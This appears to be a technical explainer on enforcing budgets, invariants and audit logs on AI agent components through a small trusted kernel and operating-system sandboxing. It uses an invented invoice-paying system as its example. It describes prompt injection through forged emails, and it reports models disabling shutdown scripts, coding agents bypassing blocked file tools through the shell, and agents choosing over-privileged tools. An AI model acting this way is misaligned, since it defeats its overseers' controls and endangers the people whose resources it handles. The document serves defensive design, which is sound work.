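# Enforcing Budgets, Invariants and Audit Logs on AI Components with a Small Trusted Kernel

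## What the kernel, the components and their scopes are

An AI system often consists of several programs that divide a job between them, with a language model choosing the next step in some or all of them. Each program needs access to resources such as files, other programs or money. An old idea in computer security is to send all such access through a kernel, a small program that people have examined carefully and that refuses any request outside limits set in advance. (Below, "operating-system kernel" means the core of an operating system such as Linux.) The programs the kernel controls are the components, and a component's scope is the set of things it may read, write, call and spend.

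The example throughout is an invented system that pays a small company's invoices. It has five components, each driven by a language model. Reader extracts invoices from the incoming mail, Memory keeper maintains notes about suppliers, Planner decides what to pay, Ledger writer keeps the accounts, and Payer instructs the bank. The company allows them a combined 200,000 tokens per run and £5,000 of payments per day. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model handles text. The components can reach the mail server, the files and the bank only by sending requests to the kernel, which carries out or refuses each request and records which it did.

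### Why the components are only semi-trusted

The company trusts its components to be useful, but not to stay within their limits. They might exceed those limits in several ways. The simplest is a mistake, such as Reader dropping a decimal point and turning £1,200.00 into £120,000.

Text can also mislead a component. For example, an email might say that a supplier has changed banks and wants every outstanding sum sent to the new account today. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is known as prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains that it is hard to stop because a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, with no built-in line between instructions and data. He doubts that the attack can ever be prevented completely, and advises developers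 to constrain the system's actions with ordinary deterministic code outside the model. OWASP, a software-security organisation, links prompt injection to six of the ten risk categories on its list for AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

Finally, a component may pursue something other than its task even without an attacker. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) cites experiments by Palisade Research in which reasoning models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep running. In some trials, they did this despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

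Researchers disagree about how much of this to assume. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats the agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it never breaks the rules on purpose but may take planted text for an instruction. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a much harsher assumption, allowing for a model that cooperates fully with an attacker. The harsher assumption is better for setting limits and requires little extra work, because a request to pay £120,000 fails the same check whether it came from a slip, a forged email or the model's own aims. The check does not address the cause, however. Odersky and colleagues state that their system does not prevent hostile text from influencing the agent, only from leading to actions the agent has no right to take.

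### One request through the kernel

Say Payer asks to send £1,200 to a paper supplier, Hartley, against invoice 118.

The kernel first establishes which component is making a request. It cannot take the name from the request, since any component could write "Payer" there. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, describes a remedy in which the system adds the sender's number to each message. When process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot affect the first number.

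Next the kernel looks up the caller's scope to check whether Payer may make payments and whether Hartley is on the list of suppliers it may pay. Builders often omit the second check. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of three agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build such systems. All three control which tools a model can call, but none checks the values inside each call by default. With only this default control, Payer could use the payment tool with any amount and any account number.

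The kernel then checks the budget, which is a cap on something countable, and the invariants, which are conditions that must hold after every permitted action. A £1,200 payment passes if £3,400 has already gone out today, since the total would be £4,600, but fails if £4,000 has gone out, since the total would be £5,200. One invariant in the invoice system is that no invoice is paid twice, so the kernel also confirms that nothing has yet been paid against invoice 118.

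The kernel now records the decision, with the caller, the request and the reason, before it contacts the bank. A crash between the two steps can therefore leave an entry without a payment, which somebody can investigate, but it can't leave a payment unrecorded. The kernel contacts the bank using a password that Payer never holds. The connection may drop halfway and leave it unclear whether the money moved. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, handles this cautiously by counting an attempt that has passed the checks against its quota even if nobody knows how it ended.

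Finally, the kernel returns the result to Payer, and it must also report any refusal. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for language-model agents, requires this when the monitor holds an action and then refuses it, because an agent that doesn't receive the refusal will continue as though the action had happened. Under Dobrin and Chmiel's rule, an action does not go ahead if the kernel is unreachable, returns an error or sends a reply that makes no sense.

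If Payer has no other route to the bank, these steps guarantee that no more than £5,000 leaves in a day and that invoice 118 receives at most one payment. They do not show that Hartley delivered any paper. *Agenra* describes a similar case in which a monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up an address, but the message goes to the wrong place because an attacker has altered the directory. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that its operators forgot to write.

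### The access matrix

A single table, called an access matrix, can show the scopes of all five components, except for spending. In Lampson's definition, each row belongs to something that has access, each column to an object that needs protection, and each cell holds a set of rights. In this table, "add" is the right to append new entries without changing old ones.

| | Mail | Invoices | Notes | Payment orders | Accounts | Bank |
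|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | read | add | – | – | – | – |
| Memory keeper | – | read | read, write | – | – | – |
| Planner | – | read | read | add | read | – |
| Ledger writer | – | – | – | read | read, add | – |
| Payer | – | – | – | read | – | pay |

(All five may also call the language model, which the table omits.)

Each row lists what one component may do. Payer, for example, can only read payment orders and make payments. Each column lists which components may use one object. The Bank column has a single entry, so anyone investigating a missing sum knows which component made the request. The Notes column has two entries, which together mean that Planner reads whatever Memory keeper writes.

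Eighteen of the thirty cells are empty, and in a large system nearly all of them would be, so designers rarely store the whole table. They can keep each row with the component it describes, as a list of capabilities, or each column with its object, as an access control list. Capability lists make it easy to find everything Planner can touch but hard to find every component that can touch the accounts, and access control lists do the reverse.

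Lampson's matrix could also contain rights over the matrix itself. For example, a process with "owner" access to a file could grant other processes access to it. Such rights make the matrix much harder to interpret, as Saltzer and Schroeder showed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever get at file X, one must check whether O'Hara is on the list for X, whether O'Hara can change that list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. In the invoice system, no component holds such a right. Only the company's staff can edit the matrix, so checking a component's current entries is enough.

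### Rights from identity and rights from capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the choice between storing rows and storing columns is more than bookkeeping, and counts the supposed equivalence of the two methods among the myths it disputes.

Saltzer and Schroeder compare an access control list to a shop clerk who checks each customer against a list of people with credit, so access depends on who the customer is. A capability is more like a door key. It is an unforgeable token that names an object and lets whoever presents it use that object in stated ways.

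The difference matters when one program hands work to another. Suppose Planner starts a short-lived helper to check the arithmetic on invoice 118. If rights depend on who runs a program, the helper runs as Planner and gets every right in Planner's row, including the right to issue payment orders. With capabilities, Planner gives the helper one token that only lets it read invoice 118. According to a 2016 summary of the paper, *Capability Myths Demolished* concludes that access control lists cannot support this kind of minimal delegation to new processes. It also concludes that basing rights on identity exposes systems to the confused deputy problem, in which outsiders trick a program into using its rights for their purposes.

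Capabilities have a drawback for logging because checking one doesn't show how the holder got it. Saltzer and Schroeder concede that accountability in such systems can be hard to pin down. They observe that most real systems combine capabilities with access lists, so that people set the rights in a list and the system uses temporary tickets underneath. The invoice system could do the same. Staff would edit the matrix, the kernel would issue tokens from it at the start of each run, and every request would carry both a token and the caller's name, supplied by the system.

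Odersky and colleagues instead build capabilities into a programming language. Their agent writes short Scala programs, in which access to a file is a value the program must hold. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that uses access it has not declared.

### What makes a kernel worth relying on

Everything so far assumes that the checks happen and that they work. The standard conditions for this come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. A misled component is in a similar position. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes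 to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do.

Anderson set three criteria for the mechanism. It must be tamperproof, because a check that its subjects can alter is useless. It must always be invoked, and any exempt program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and testing are complete, because otherwise nobody can justify saying it works in every case.

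The report then applied the criteria to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself is treated as the reference monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was not safe from tampering either, since testers had already broken into it several times.

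Designers of monitors for AI agents still judge their work by Anderson's criteria, though somewhat loosely. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor that sits between the model and its tools, in a separate process that the agent cannot modify. The monitor is the only path to the tools "under the deployment model", which whoever installs it must ensure. For the last criterion, the paper offers four layers of fixed rules that can be tested separately, which is a weaker claim than a complete analysis of the whole. *Kairos* assumes that its monitor is tamperproof and small. These qualifications are reasonable, because whether a monitor meets the criteria depends heavily on what surrounds it.

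That wider set is called the trusted computing base. It includes all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. "Trusted" means only that the policy depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. For the invoice system, the base includes the kernel, the operating-system kernel beneath it, the processor, the program that starts each component and assigns its name, and the files that hold the matrix. Anderson's account assumed correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Odersky and colleagues list a compiler, a code library and the runtime that executes the agent's programs, plus an optional local language model for handling confidential text.

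A language model is an awkward thing to include among the components that security depends on. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that many agent systems in effect do this by relying on the model's training to keep it from forbidden acts. They consider a monitor that denies 99% of unauthorised requests. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and real attackers do better because they search for wording that works. This is a strong reason to write the kernel as ordinary deterministic code, short enough to read in full and perhaps to prove correct.

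### The principles behind the design

Saltzer and Schroeder gave eight design principles for protection, and four of them directly shape the kernel. One is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Their reason is that normal use seldom involves forbidden actions, so it doesn't reveal a hole in an access check. Someone has to find the hole by reading the code line by line.

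Under fail-safe defaults, the kernel refuses any request that no rule permits. If staff forget to give Ledger writer access to the accounts, they will find out the same morning. If the system instead allowed everything not explicitly forbidden, and staff forgot to bar Reader from the bank, they would not find out until money went missing.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It is also a reason not to reuse the results of earlier checks. If the company removes Hartley from the supplier list at noon, a kernel that relies on an approval from that morning will keep paying Hartley.

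The principle of least privilege is that a component should have only the rights its task needs. This limits the damage from a mistake or an attack, and after an incident it shortens the list of programs that could have been responsible.

The kernel is in tension with one of the other four principles, "least common mechanism", which warns against machinery that every user shares and depends on. Such machinery can become a path for information between users, and a flaw in it harms all of them. A kernel is shared in this way, which is another reason to keep it small. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not as absolute rules.

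Deployed agents tend to have a lot of access. Christodorescu and colleagues sorted 11 real attacks by the security principles they violated. One of these, a data theft through Microsoft Copilot, violated both least privilege and complete mediation. A survey of 100 production agents, covered in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), found that 98% combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. The invoice matrix divides these capabilities among components. Only Reader opens outside mail and only Payer can reach the bank, but text from an email can still reach Planner through the invoice records.

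A component whose read scope is too wide can build profiles of everyone whose data passes through the system, which is surveillance even if it never changes a record. Too wide a write scope lets a component steer others through the data they read, making it a shadow controller that directs work without authority.

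## Choosing where to place the kernel and closing the paths around it

The limits on Payer hold only if it has no route to the bank except through the kernel, so a builder has to decide where in the machine to run the kernel's checks. The table compares six placements, ordered by how much an attacker would have to break to get past them.

| Placement | Can check | Misses | Relies on | Main cost |
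|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Anything people can put into words | Whatever the model does despite them | The model | Almost nothing |
| Check inside one tool | That tool's arguments | The same action through another tool | The tool's code | A few lines per tool |
| Gate process for all tool calls | Caller, tool name and arguments | What a tool does once it starts | The gate and the tools | An extra step per call |
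| Operating-system controls | Files, sockets and processes | The purpose of an action | The operating-system kernel | Detailed rules for each platform |
| Virtual machine | Traffic in and out of the whole machine | Everything inside it | The hypervisor, which runs the machine | Memory and start-up time |
| Capability microkernel | Every use of memory, devices and messages | The purpose of an action | A very small core and the hardware | Porting or rewriting software |

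### Rules in the prompt and checks inside tools

The easiest option is to tell Payer in its prompt never to send more than £5,000 a day. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) graded common defences by Anderson's three criteria in *Ring-0 by Default*, and prompt rules failed all three. The model may not follow the rule, hostile text in the same input can override it, and nobody can inspect a neural network closely enough to confirm what the rule does. Prompt rules are still useful because a component told its limits will make fewer requests that the kernel has to refuse.

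Developers can instead put the check in the code of a tool. Li and colleagues tested how well this works on three coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In one experiment, each agent had to write a file outside its assigned folder. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even in the agent's most permissive mode ("bypass"), and neither a ".." in the path nor a symbolic link got round the check. But a shell command wrote the same file. In all five runs with a real model, the agent ended up using the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. No attacker was involved; the agent was trying to finish its task.

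The shell also worked in bypass mode under the other two agents. In their stricter modes, Codex CLI used an operating-system sandbox and Claude Code asked the user for permission, and both safeguards were effective.

A second experiment found the same gap in network access. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they are contacting, but a scripted shell command reached an internal host under all three agents. With a real model, Codex CLI reached the host in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one. Claude Code never tried, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's behavior rather than to any protection.

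### How much protection agents took over from operating systems

These experiments are part of a wider comparison between coding agents and operating systems. Coding agents now manage files, processes, network connections and saved state, which are traditionally an operating system's jobs. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the agents' version of each in documentation, source code and research papers.

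Only 11 of the 116 mechanisms carried over to agents intact. Another 26 were "degraded", meaning that agents have these functions but protect them only through the model's obedience or a check that another route avoids. A further 14 behave differently in agents, and 65 have no counterpart. (Nine of the 116 are also labeled "novel", including the token, a computing resource that is also money.) Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as privilege levels, quotas and tamper-proof logs. Four of the 11 intact mechanisms are also protections, but they work at the border between the agent and its host, so they don't separate one part of the agent from another.

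It is often unclear from documentation whether code or only prompt text enforces a limit. To find out, Li and colleagues ran 13 experiments covering 25 of the mechanisms, each in a fresh container with no internet access. In the scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test whether the software would block an action whatever a model chose. In the real-model runs, usually five for each case, the model chose the calls. The results matched the paper analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven, and changed two from missing to degraded.

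The study has clear limits. It ran all three agents on the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and without their interactive interfaces. It also used fixed product versions, so updates will change some of the results. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. 84 of the verdicts rest on analysis, without an experiment or cited measurement. Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if those verdicts changed as often as the tested ones did. But they did not choose the 25 they tested at random, so the rate may not carry over. The count of 65 therefore deserves less weight than the finding about tools, which anyone with one of these agents can check by asking it to use the shell.

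### A gate for every tool call

A builder can close this gap by sending all tool calls, including shell commands, through one program. The kernel in the invoice system works this way. Each payment request names a supplier, an invoice and an amount, so the kernel's rules can refer to all three.

The gate has to run as a separate process, because a component that can run code in the gate's process can also alter the gate. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of systems that lack this separation. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit shares a process with the agents it governs. AIOS, a research system for running agents, has an interface modelled on system calls, but agents inside its server share the server's memory and can call the underlying functions directly.

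Some products use a language model as the gate. Li and colleagues tested the gates in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure, including empty replies and dropped connections. Both gates blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. Codex CLI's gate then approved all 30 harmless actions. Claude Code's approved 14 of 15 and refused the other with a message that the agent could try another tool.

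Both monitors read text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI's monitor stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to. Li and colleagues did not try to persuade either monitor to approve something harmful, so the risk is plausible but not demonstrated. They did measure token use, and found that each check used about 6,000 input tokens in Codex CLI and between 30,000 and 180,000 in Claude Code. A check at the top of that range would use nine tenths of the invoice system's allowance for a whole run.

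Even a deterministic gate cannot control a tool once the tool is running. Suppose the kernel lets Reader run a program that converts PDF attachments to text. The converter can open other files, start other programs and connect to the internet without another tool call.

The system can also change between the check and the action. After a gate approves a file path, another process might swap the file for a link to something else before the tool opens it. In *Landlock*, the manual for a Linux access control, Salaün (2025) warns of such races when ordinary programs guard the operating system's resources. These programs have to keep a copy of the system's state, and the copy can be wrong.

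### Controls in the operating system

To open a file or a network connection, the converter must make a system call, which is a request to the operating-system kernel. Linux offers several ways to restrict what these calls can do.

Seccomp filters a program's system calls. It can check which call the program is making and any numbers passed with it, so it can block calls that create network sockets, for example. But a program passes a filename as a pointer to memory, which a seccomp filter cannot follow, so seccomp can't allow one file and refuse another.

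Landlock restricts access by folder and by network port. A process can apply the rules to itself without administrator rights.

A third method uses eBPF, a system for loading small programs into the operating-system kernel. These programs can be attached to the kernel's security hooks, where they run whenever a process tries to open a file, connect to a server or perform some other sensitive operation, and can block the operation. Wisehart's *BpfJailer* describes a tool that Meta built this way and uses to confine AI agents, among other things. Meta had found SELinux, an older Linux access control, too slow. Landlock lacked some features Meta needed and requires each process to enrol itself, which is awkward for old or third-party software. BpfJailer can instead recognise a process by its executable file or container, and it copies the restrictions to every child process.

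Wisehart reports no measurable slowdown on any of Meta's workloads. The main drawback is complexity. Extracting file paths for the tool to match took 2,000 lines of eBPF code and hit the limits Linux sets on such programs. That is a lot of code for one check in a mechanism people are supposed to be able to verify. All three methods also depend on the operating-system kernel, which is far bigger, at tens of millions of lines for Linux.

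### A Landlock ruleset for Reader

Reader receives its mail from the kernel and returns invoices to it, so its process needs only a local socket to the kernel and no network connection. A small launcher program can enforce this restriction before Reader starts. The steps below follow the current edition of the *Landlock* manual (Salaün, 2026).

1. **Declare what the rules cover.** The launcher lists the kinds of action it wants to control: reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files, connecting to other programs' sockets, and using TCP and UDP, the main internet protocols. Landlock will deny everything on this list by default. With one exception, it does not restrict actions that the launcher leaves off, so an omission here is a hole.
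2. **Add the exceptions.** Reader may read and execute files under `/usr`, where its program and libraries are. It may read, create and write files in a scratch folder, `/var/reader`. It may also connect to the kernel's socket. There is no rule for any network port, so all TCP and UDP traffic stays blocked.
3. **Close files that are already open.** Landlock checks a file when a process opens it, so a file that was open beforehand stays usable. The launcher closes every one that Reader doesn't need.
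4. **Give up extra privileges.** Some Linux programs run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. The launcher sets a flag, `no_new_privs`, that stops Reader from gaining rights this way.
5. **Enforce the ruleset.** The launcher calls `landlock_restrict_self` and then starts Reader. The rules now apply to Reader and to every process it creates, and no process can remove them from itself. It can only add stricter ones.

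Suppose an attachment exploits a bug in the PDF converter and takes control of it. The converter is a child process of Reader, so it has the same restrictions. It can't open the accounts or contact the attacker's server. It can still fill the scratch folder with rubbish and send requests to the kernel, which will treat them as Reader's and apply Reader's scope. Reader could block these requests by adding a second ruleset, without the socket, before it runs the converter. Landlock allows up to 16 layers of rulesets and permits an action only if every layer permits it.

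The ruleset still leaves some gaps. Landlock's network rules restrict ports but not addresses, so if Reader needed port 443 for web traffic, the rule would let it contact any web server on that port. Landlock also cannot restrict certain file operations, including `stat`, which returns a file's size and dates. Its TCP rules don't apply to related protocols such as Multipath TCP. A seccomp filter can close this last gap by blocking calls that create non-local sockets, provided it also blocks `io_uring`, a Linux interface that can create sockets without the usual system call.

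The controls Landlock offers depend on the version of Linux. The March 2025 edition of Salaün's manual described no way to restrict UDP. The June 2026 edition included UDP restrictions, and the October edition added control over administrator privileges. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever restrictions the system supports, and the sample code continues without any if Landlock is missing. That is sensible for a program such as a document viewer, which people will install on many different computers. Reader's launcher should instead refuse to start Reader unless every restriction on its list is available.

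### Virtual machines and microkernels

A virtual machine gives a component a simulated computer with its own operating system. A bug in that system's Linux isn't enough to expose the host, because an attacker also has to break out through the hypervisor. The host can filter the machine's network traffic and choose which folders to share with it, but can't control what happens inside. Li and colleagues found that a sandbox around a whole agent changed none of their verdicts about protection within it. One virtual machine around all five components would protect the company's other computers, but would not stop Reader from interfering with Payer. Preventing that would require a separate virtual machine for each component, and each machine would need its own memory and time to start.

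Meta combines virtual machines with operating-system controls. According to Wisehart, the program that starts a virtual machine first confines itself with BpfJailer, so the virtual machine's process inherits the restrictions. They would still apply to an attacker who broke out of the virtual machine.

A microkernel is an operating-system kernel reduced to a few basic functions, such as managing memory and passing messages. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. In a capability microkernel such as seL4, a program can use only the memory, devices and message channels it holds capabilities for, so a program that starts without capabilities can't use any of them. Li and colleagues cite seL4 as proof that a real kernel can be small enough to verify, as Anderson required.

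The drawback is that most of the software an AI component needs is written for Linux or something like it. A builder has to port that software or run Linux in a virtual machine on top of the microkernel, which brings back the problem of controlling what happens inside the virtual machine. A microkernel also doesn't check payments against invoices. If Payer holds a capability to send messages to the bank program, the microkernel will deliver a request for £120,000 just as it would one for £1,200.

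### Combining purpose and effect

The stronger placements thus have less information about what an action is for. In an example from Salaün's (2026) companion guide to *Landlock*, Linux blocks a write to the system's password file and records the process (`sh`), the path (`/etc/passwd`) and the missing right (`fs.write_file`), but not the task that led to the attempt. A tool gate receives Reader's request to convert an invoice, but no information about which files the converter then opens.

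Sometimes a layer in between suits both purposes. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. Rules about clicks would be nearly useless, because the same click can place an order or cancel one. A sandbox called ceLLMate therefore applies its rules to the HTTP messages that the browser sends to the website, which show the action more directly. However, ceLLMate needs information from the website's developers to interpret these messages, and many other tools have no such layer.

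*AgentKernel* uses both kinds of check for each tool call. If Reader asks to convert `invoice-118.pdf`, fixed rules first compare the request with Reader's rights and with the access the converter's developer said the tool would need. An ambiguous or high-impact request can also go to a language model, and from there to a person. A privileged background program then writes an allowlist for this one call. It might contain one PDF to read, one text file to write and no network addresses.

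The background program loads the allowlist into eBPF hooks before the converter starts, and the list applies to every process the converter creates. If one of these processes tries an action that isn't on the list, the program pauses it, so even a malicious converter can't go beyond the list. The list contains only what the developer, the operator and the current context all permit, so one careless setting can't widen it beyond what the others allow.

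Zou and colleagues argue for their design but report no measurements, so the overhead of creating a new allowlist for every call is unknown. Meta's experience doesn't settle this, because BpfJailer assigns processes to standing roles and does not work out new rules each time. The trusted computing base is also large, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. It includes a remote identity registry, the local kernel, its connections to models, tools and storage, and the eBPF system in Linux. The eBPF part would need a replacement on macOS or Windows.

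An allowlist also can't check everything that matters, such as the amount of a payment. To allow payments, the list must include the bank's address, and Linux can't read the amount inside an encrypted connection. The trusted kernel still has to check each payment before sending it.

For the invoice system, it is probably enough to run the kernel as a separate gate process and have a launcher give each component a fixed Landlock ruleset and seccomp filter when it starts. This is simpler, and the components do much the same work every day, so the access they need rarely changes. Allowlists for individual calls make more sense for an agent that uses many different tools, since a fixed ruleset would have to permit everything that any of those tools might need.

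### Listing every path to a resource

All of these designs assume that the component has no other way to reach the resource. *AgentKernel* states this assumption explicitly and leaves the installer to make it true. The installer can begin by listing the paths to each resource, preferably working back from the resource, because a review that starts from the components tends to find only the paths that somebody meant to build. For the company's bank account, the procedure might go as follows.

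1. **List every way to move the money.** Besides the payment interface that the kernel uses, there may be the bank's website, a page for setting up standing orders, and a folder from which a program uploads batches of payments.
2. **Write down what each route requires.** This could be a network connection, a password, a file or a local socket.
3. **Find every copy of those things.** Passwords turn up in settings files, backups and logs. They also turn up in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Li and colleagues found that, under all three agents, one process could read the environment variables of another belonging to the same user. Running each component under a separate user account closes that route.
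4. **Look for other names for the same file.** Wisehart describes how a bind mount can make a folder appear in a second place, so that a rule about the original path no longer covers it. Hard links and renamed folders cause similar trouble.
5. **Look for programs that could act for the component.** A child process inherits its parent's restrictions, but a service that is already running does not. If Reader can add a job to the system's task scheduler, the scheduler will run it with its own rights. A component's own settings file belongs on the list too. All three agents could rewrite theirs in bypass mode, although Li and colleagues did not test whether the changes took effect.
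6. **Block each path or send it through the kernel, then try it.** A script is better for this than a model, which may simply not attempt the action. The tester should look at the state of the machine afterwards and not trust a tool's report. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a tool printed "deleted" after the agent had refused the command. In another, a check for leftover data passed only because the data had never arrived.

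Somebody should repeat the exercise whenever the company adds a tool or a service. The list may still be incomplete, so it is a good idea to block all network access by default and allow only what each component needs, which also blocks network routes that nobody thought of.

### Refusing when the kernel is down

The kernel will sometimes crash or restart for an update. If the components can keep acting while it is down, an attacker can easily bypass every check by crashing the kernel, perhaps by flooding it with requests.

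Refusing everything also causes problems. Wisehart notes that virtual machines may be unable to start while BpfJailer is down. For the invoice system, refusing is still clearly the better choice, because an hour without payments means some suppliers get their money an hour late, while an hour without limits could empty the account. The choice is harder when stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for a component that controls a cooling system. Its designer needs to choose a safe fallback in advance, such as running the pumps at a fixed speed, so that the equipment keeps running without giving the component unchecked control if the kernel fails.

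Refusal is most reliable when it doesn't depend on any code noticing the failure. If only the kernel holds the bank password and only the kernel's process can connect to the bank, Payer can't make payments while the kernel is down. Linux also enforces the Landlock rulesets whether or not the trusted kernel is running. On some machines, Meta goes further and loads BpfJailer during start-up, after which nobody can remove it without a reboot.

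The company's staff will still need a way to pay an urgent bill during an outage, such as logging in to the bank's website themselves. Without one, somebody under pressure will eventually paste the bank password into Payer's settings.

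## Deciding what each component may do

Even a well-placed kernel can enforce only the scopes that people write for it. The access matrix shows that Payer may make payments, but not to whom, for how much or for how long.

### From a task to a list of rights

A builder can fill in the rest by following one task from start to finish.

1. **List the steps.** To pay invoice 118, Reader files it, Planner checks it and issues an order, Payer pays, and Ledger writer records the payment.
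2. **Write down the rights each step needs.** These cover the tools a component may call, the arguments it may pass to them, the data it may get back, and whether it may hand any of these rights to another program.
3. **Grant each right only while its step lasts.**
4. **Narrow the rights at every delegation.** A helper gets what its part of the job needs, and never more than the component that started it.

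| Step | Tool | Arguments allowed | Data returned | Right ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader files the invoice | Add an invoice | One record, linked to one email | Record number | Once the record exists |
| Planner checks it | Read the accounts | Hartley only | Hartley's unpaid invoices | When Planner decides |
| Planner orders payment | Add a payment order | Invoice 118, with its supplier and amount | Order number | After one order |
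| Payer pays | Pay | Hartley's account on file, £1,200 | Success or failure | After one payment, or at midnight |
| Ledger writer records it | Add an account entry | The order for invoice 118 | Entry number | After one entry |

Only Planner may delegate, and only its right to read, so its arithmetic helper cannot issue an order.

The last column matters because a kernel can check every call correctly and still leave a component holding rights it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes correct checks on single calls from least privilege over a grant's lifetime. The usual remedy is a credential that expires automatically, as AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends. The kernel should also cancel a helper's tokens without waiting for the helper to stop. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success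 and removed the task from its list while the process kept running.

The condition that starts a right needs as much care as the one that ends it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide risky tools from an agent until some condition holds, such as a confirmed recipient. In their tests, this stopped injected text from triggering the hidden tools, but it failed when the text could forge the confirmation. In the invoice system, an email containing "payment approved" must never activate Payer's right to pay.

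Current agents mostly skip the fourth step. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had coding agents start sub-agents, which are helpers that take on part of a task. They tested three agents, each in three permission modes, and in all 45 runs the sub-agent wrote outside the assigned folder if and only if its parent could. A sub-agent with a trivial job can therefore do as much damage as the agent that started it.

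*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that limits the rights it delegates. The software around the agent sets a ceiling on rights for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. To start a sub-agent, the main agent must state the sub-agent's role, its part of the task and its rights, which must fall within the ceiling. Hostile text can still lead the main agent to request more rights than a sub-agent needs, but only up to the ceiling.

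### Scopes written by hand or learned from recordings

The company's staff can write the table above by hand because the invoice system's work is regular. Handwritten rules are predictable, but they take expertise to write and are easy to get wrong. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rules also tend to suit an agent badly when its tasks vary.

Another method is to record what a component does in normal runs and limit its scope to that. This can reveal a lot of unneeded access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. But a month of recordings will miss whatever happens once a year, and if an attack succeeds during that month, the attacker's actions become part of the scope.

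Recordings of language-model agents have a further problem because the agents often use more power than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios in which any of six tools could do the job. Three tools were ordinary and three were needlessly powerful, for example because they bypassed a safety check. Of 11 models, six used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried ordinary one was still available. The rates ranged from under 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B. Newer GPT and Claude models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates are dated.

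Temporary failures, such as a dropped connection, made the agents much less careful. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in five scenarios. It switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two ordinary tools in 35.

One easy remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tests such labels on the same scenarios. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried every ordinary one. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer low privilege. In the best case, the share of scenarios an agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, a large gain that still leaves out nearly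 half of them. A recording of the tools a component used is therefore a reasonable first draft of its scope, provided that somebody then removes the ones it didn't need.

### Progent

When an agent's tasks vary, a language model can derive a new scope from each request, and fixed rules can check the model's work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write rules about tools and their arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

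The model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before any outside text can influence it, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ is the proposed replacement, then a program called an SMT solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new rules allow nothing the old ones forbade. If so, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval.

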